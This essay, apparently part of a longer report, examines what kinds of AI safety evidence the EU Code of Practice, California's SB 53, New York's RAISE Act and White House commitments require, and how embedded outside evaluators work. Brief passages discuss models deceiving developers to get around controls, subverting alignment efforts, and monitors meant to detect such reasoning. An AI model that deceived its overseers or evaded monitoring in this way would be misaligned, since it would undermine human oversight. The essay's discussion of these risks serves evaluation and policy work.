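Developers can use the same argument to withhold a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a real safety concern, but a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR could at least describe which of its conclusions depended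 on the missing material. Developers also leave out much that would be harmless to publish, such as the number of prompts in a test, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. In Kaur's review, only one published result gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

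## What regulators and outside evaluators ask for

Governments have mostly let developers choose what kind of safety evidence to gather. The main rules as of December 2026 require the largest developers to assess severe risks, explain their reasoning and report serious incidents. Few clauses specify whether a developer must show that a harm is possible, measure how often it happens or determine how much the system adds to it.

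### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. The chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, as the date from which the Commission could demand information, access models or recall them. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

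The Code doesn't use the terms "existence claim", "rate estimate" and "counterfactual claim", so the third column of this table is an interpretation.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Kind of claim | Evidence it may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Test what the model can do, tends to do and causes | Any of the three | Benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and others |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Rate estimate, with severity | Numbers, or a label such as "moderate" |
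| Measure 4.1 | Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Mainly existence claims about capability | Measurable tiers, with a safety margin |
| Measure 7.3 | Compare the risk with and without safeguards | Counterfactual claim about the safeguards | The developer's own risk estimates |
| Appendix 2.2 | Show that a model is no riskier than an accepted one | Counterfactual claim about another model | Quick benchmarks, and no known reason for concern |
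| Appendix 3.3 | Test the safeguards under attack | Existence claim or rate estimate | Jailbreaking and similar attacks |

Measure 3.2 lists kinds of evidence only as examples, so a developer can substitute one for another as long as its methods are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and include some open-ended testing. It could examine the risk of biological weapons with either a virology exam or an uplift trial. But Appendix 1.4 describes that risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is a counterfactual claim. An exam has no control group, so it can't establish how far the barriers have fallen. On a strict reading of "appropriate", the developer would need an uplift trial or a good reason for not running one. Appendix 1.4 also doesn't specify a baseline, so the developer could compare against a world without AI or against today's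 world, with every rival model available.

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability but allows it to be given in words. Two developers could both write "moderate" when one means 30 fraudulent messages a day and the other means 3,000. Measure 4.1 is stricter because its tiers must be measurable, but developers define those tiers by capability and may leave risk estimates out.

The safety margin is one of the Code's better ideas. Developers have to allow for tests that understate the model's capabilities, safeguards that attackers get around, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". OpenAI's comparison of a launch test with models' later behaviour is the kind of record developers need for the last of these.

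Two clauses involve comparing one model with another. Under Appendix 2.2, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if its scores on quick benchmarks are no more than negligibly higher, and the developer foresees no new route to harm and knows of no other reason for greater risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. Using benchmarks this way is reasonable while scores are low, but if both models score 98 percent, the match establishes very little, because one might still be much better at helping a novice in a laboratory.

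Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security rules if anybody can download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model.

The Code is less demanding about statistics. Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but not construct validity, which many benchmarks lack. It also sets no sample size. Developers must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a judge mislabels 10 percent of replies, a random sample of five will include no mistakes 59 percent of the time. The AI Office can and should ask for more samples.

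Appendix 3.4 suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Participants in Active Site's trial spent twice that long in the laboratory, so a developer that keeps to the suggested minimum is more likely to run benchmarks and red teams than a serious uplift trial.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Developers choose their own tests and must describe them. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the law aims to increase transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

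The law does separate some kinds of evidence through its definitions. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The definition excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which makes it a counterfactual test with an internet-only baseline. A developer can defend a model's answer by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival chatbot provides it. This prevents companies from justifying gradually higher risk by citing each other's releases.

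It is less clear how this applies to a plan that a chatbot assembles from public facts, as in GAO's covert tests. A prosecutor could argue that the plan itself was not public, even if the developer objected that the facts in it already were.

Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This protects developers who test rigorously. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, as SB 53 is titled, also requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally. Those summaries could cover a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which has no public launch to prompt a report.

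New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version legislators passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving courts to decide what evidence established such a risk. The amended law relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

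### NIST guidance

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, with no penalty for developers who ignore it, but it separates kinds of evidence more clearly. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, advises evaluators to define what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark. A January 2025 draft on misuse recommends considering marginal risk. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar ones. Together, these recommendations and this distinction cover much of what the EU Code leaves open.

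### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. One is to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until then, an auditor may have little to check a company against except the company's own policies.

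An internal control is a procedure such as requiring a signature before a launch or running a filter on every request. An auditor who inspects the records can certify that a control existed and worked as described over a stated period. For the imaginary assistant, an auditor might certify that the fraud filter ran on all 10 million daily requests and that the published miss rate matches the test records. Neither finding would establish how many additional frauds the assistant causes.

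Such an audit could still be very useful. For example, an auditor who compared the filter's logs with a full list of ways to access the model could have found that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on contractors' platforms.

Certifying that a model is safe is a much larger claim than certifying procedures. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in an early post that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify safety. Methods have improved since, but an auditor certifying safety today would still need estimates that nobody has, such as the number of people attempting serious crimes. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. Legislators should first decide whether they want auditors to certify procedures or safety.

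### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms with access similar to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Evaluation awareness also makes tests of the finished model harder to trust.

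Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. The distinction in its title is right, because evaluators with full access must still decide what to look for, and they can examine one part of a system thoroughly while missing a serious problem in another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

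Apollo's answer, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is for developers to state their safety claims and for evaluators to try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to the danger that a model might subvert its developers' efforts to align or control it. A developer would have to be able to claim that:

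- training didn't reward subversion
- strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it while in use inside the company
- monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Stating the claims in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards what a test was meant to establish. Some claims are harder to test than others. No number of clean transcripts can fully verify that a model never attempted subversion, though a single transcript of an attempt would disprove it. A clean record is reassuring only if the monitors can detect subversion, so it would make sense to test them first with planted examples.

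Apollo Research is now trying embedded evaluation at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, with limits on what it can access and the right to explain those limits publicly. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16 and presented them as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12. The agreements can fulfill the Accord and still fall short of Altman's promise, because the Accord's pledge was weaker.

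GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends going further, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. A four-month pilot can find problems and test the working arrangements, but its conclusions will become outdated as quickly as those of any other test of current models.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators can examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish, then publish their conclusions.

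Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. This is an improvement, since Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier review of its risk report. But the company can still redact the evidence, as it did in the first results, published in November. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

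A reader of the assessment therefore learns what METR believes and roughly what kind of evidence it saw, but can't check whether another expert would interpret that evidence the same way. Giving a second evaluator the same material would help. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several evaluators at each company and openness about their disagreements. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

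Evaluators' independence matters more when readers have to take their conclusions on trust. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's own standard for independence, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't deal with the hope of future access, which gives evaluators a reason to be gentle even if nobody offers them payment.

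These gaps are serious. They mean that an evaluator could have a conflict of interest and still meet the standard, but they don't show how often conflicts change a finding. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning more than once, which is some evidence against the suspicion that evaluators withhold criticism of developers they depend on, but it doesn't show what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

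The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. That could make evaluators less dependent on pleasing companies to get more work. The federation goes too far in saying that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or their chosen vendors, because GAO ran its own covert tests. But GAO had no access to the companies' internal records, and independently funded evaluators might not get that access either, however good they are, without some legal power to demand it.

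### What companies do with the findings

Evaluations reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

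The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. A response counted only if it was a specific change, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent may include problems that companies fixed without publicly describing the fix. If they had quietly fixed 65 of the 154 problems, they would have acted on half of the significant findings, but the published figure would still be 86 percent. The general assurances that companies gave GAO after its covert tests wouldn't meet the Belfer criteria even if they were true. Still, outsiders can't verify a fix that nobody describes, so the study is good evidence that the public record of responses is poor.

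The right response also depends on the kind of finding. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce generally tells a developer first about a reproducible security flaw with a specific fix, and for public systems it normally publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case about flaws in behaviour, such as flattery or deception, which may have no quick fix. A developer can respond to a report of a jailbreak by repairing the weakness and letting the evaluator try again. A report of excessive flattery calls for a new estimate of how often it happens, because a single response without flattery would establish very little. Transluce warns that confidentiality agreements may prevent it from following its policy, which is another reason for evaluators to publish their terms.

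The EU Code partly protects disclosure. Developers who follow it may not normally delay publication of independent evaluators' findings from the Code's monitoring programme for more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the Code's conditions.

### The comparison with drugs

The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, modelled on those in industries such as food, energy and medicine. Drug regulation is an especially useful comparison because it separates two kinds of evidence that AI developers often report together. Before approval, a company generally has to show in controlled trials that its drug works. After approval, regulators watch for side effects that the trials were too small or too short to reveal.

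Even a large trial can miss a lot that this later surveillance could find. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, its rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If 10 million people take the drug, that rate would mean 10,000 cases. Like AI incident reports, doctors' reports alone can't establish the rate.

For AI, the nearest equivalents are uplift trials before release and monitoring afterwards. The comparison fails in several ways, most importantly on the burden of proof. A drug trial that finds no significant benefit usually counts against approval, so a company has a strong reason to run a trial large enough to detect one. An uplift trial looks for harm, so a finding of no significant effect helps the developer unless the regulator adopts a rule-out standard like the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.

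A drug also stays chemically the same after approval, whereas a developer may change a chatbot's filters a week later. Germs can evolve resistance to a drug, but a fraudster may read an AI system's safety report and deliberately plan around it. Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patients who take it, who can be asked what they took. The victims of AI misuse may never have used the system, so their injuries are much harder to trace back to it.

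### The case for acting on weak evidence

Regulators have a good reason not to wait for conclusive trials. A rule that lets them act only after someone proves harm permits any harm that occurs before then. The European Commission's Code therefore invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with current data.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, releasing it without extra protections would cost $1 billion. Protections that cost $20 million and would prevent this harm are worth $100 million on average, five times their cost, even though the model is probably harmless. A regulator could not demand them under a rule that required proof of danger.

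Nobody can prove a system safe, but the calculation doesn't justify a nervous regulator blocking every system for that reason. If the chance of danger were 1 percent, the protections would be worth only $10 million, half their cost. The Code's principle of proportionality is meant to prevent such excessive demands, though a regulator who can't estimate the chance of danger will find it hard to apply.

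This reasoning doesn't justify removing scrutiny on the basis of weak evidence. Under Appendix 2.2, however, matching benchmark scores can help excuse a developer from outside evaluation. Regulators could keep using quick benchmarks to flag possible problems and require stronger evidence for an exemption.

They could also require developers to state what each result assumes, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes. If the developer of the imaginary assistant reported that its filter stops 95 percent of fraud attempts, it would have to add that this assumes real fraudsters write like its testers, can't easily open new accounts and don't have an open model to use instead. A regulator could then ask for evidence on the assumption that looked least likely to be true.
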